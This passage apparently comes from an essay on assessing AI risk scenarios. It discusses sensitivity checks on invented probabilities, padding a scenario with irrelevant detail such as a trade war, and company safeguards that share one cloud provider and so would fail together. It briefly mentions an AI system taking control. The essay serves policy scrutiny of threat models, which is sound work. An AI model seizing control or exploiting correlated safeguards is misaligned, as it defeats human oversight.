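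But an author who declines to give weights can't say that the ending is likely. If she wants to call it likely, she can at least work out how wrong her numbers would have to be to change the verdict. In the payments example, the risk is between 9% and 40.5% whatever *s* is. A government that would act on any risk above 5% could ignore the argument about shared causes, but one that would act only above 25% would need to know whether *s* was more than about a half.

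The other numbers need the same check. If each of the three original figures is twice as high as it should be, 9% becomes about 1%, and the government with the 5% threshold has to consider *s* after all. The numbers are still invented, but the check lets a critic see which ones are worth disputing.

Authors can also meet the requirements by padding. A page about chip prices and a trade war could include every kind of condition that Bareis and colleagues looked for and still have no effect on the ending. The padding may even do harm, since people tend to find a fuller description more probable. A simple check is to reverse a detail and see whether the verdict changes. If the AI system would take control whether the country won or lost the trade war, the author can cut the trade war.

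The same test works on a list of safeguards. A company that wanted to satisfy the European Commission could write 50 pages about ten separate checks on its model, all of which ran on the same cloud provider. An official who asked what would happen if that provider failed might find that all ten checks would fail together, so the company effectively had only one safeguard.
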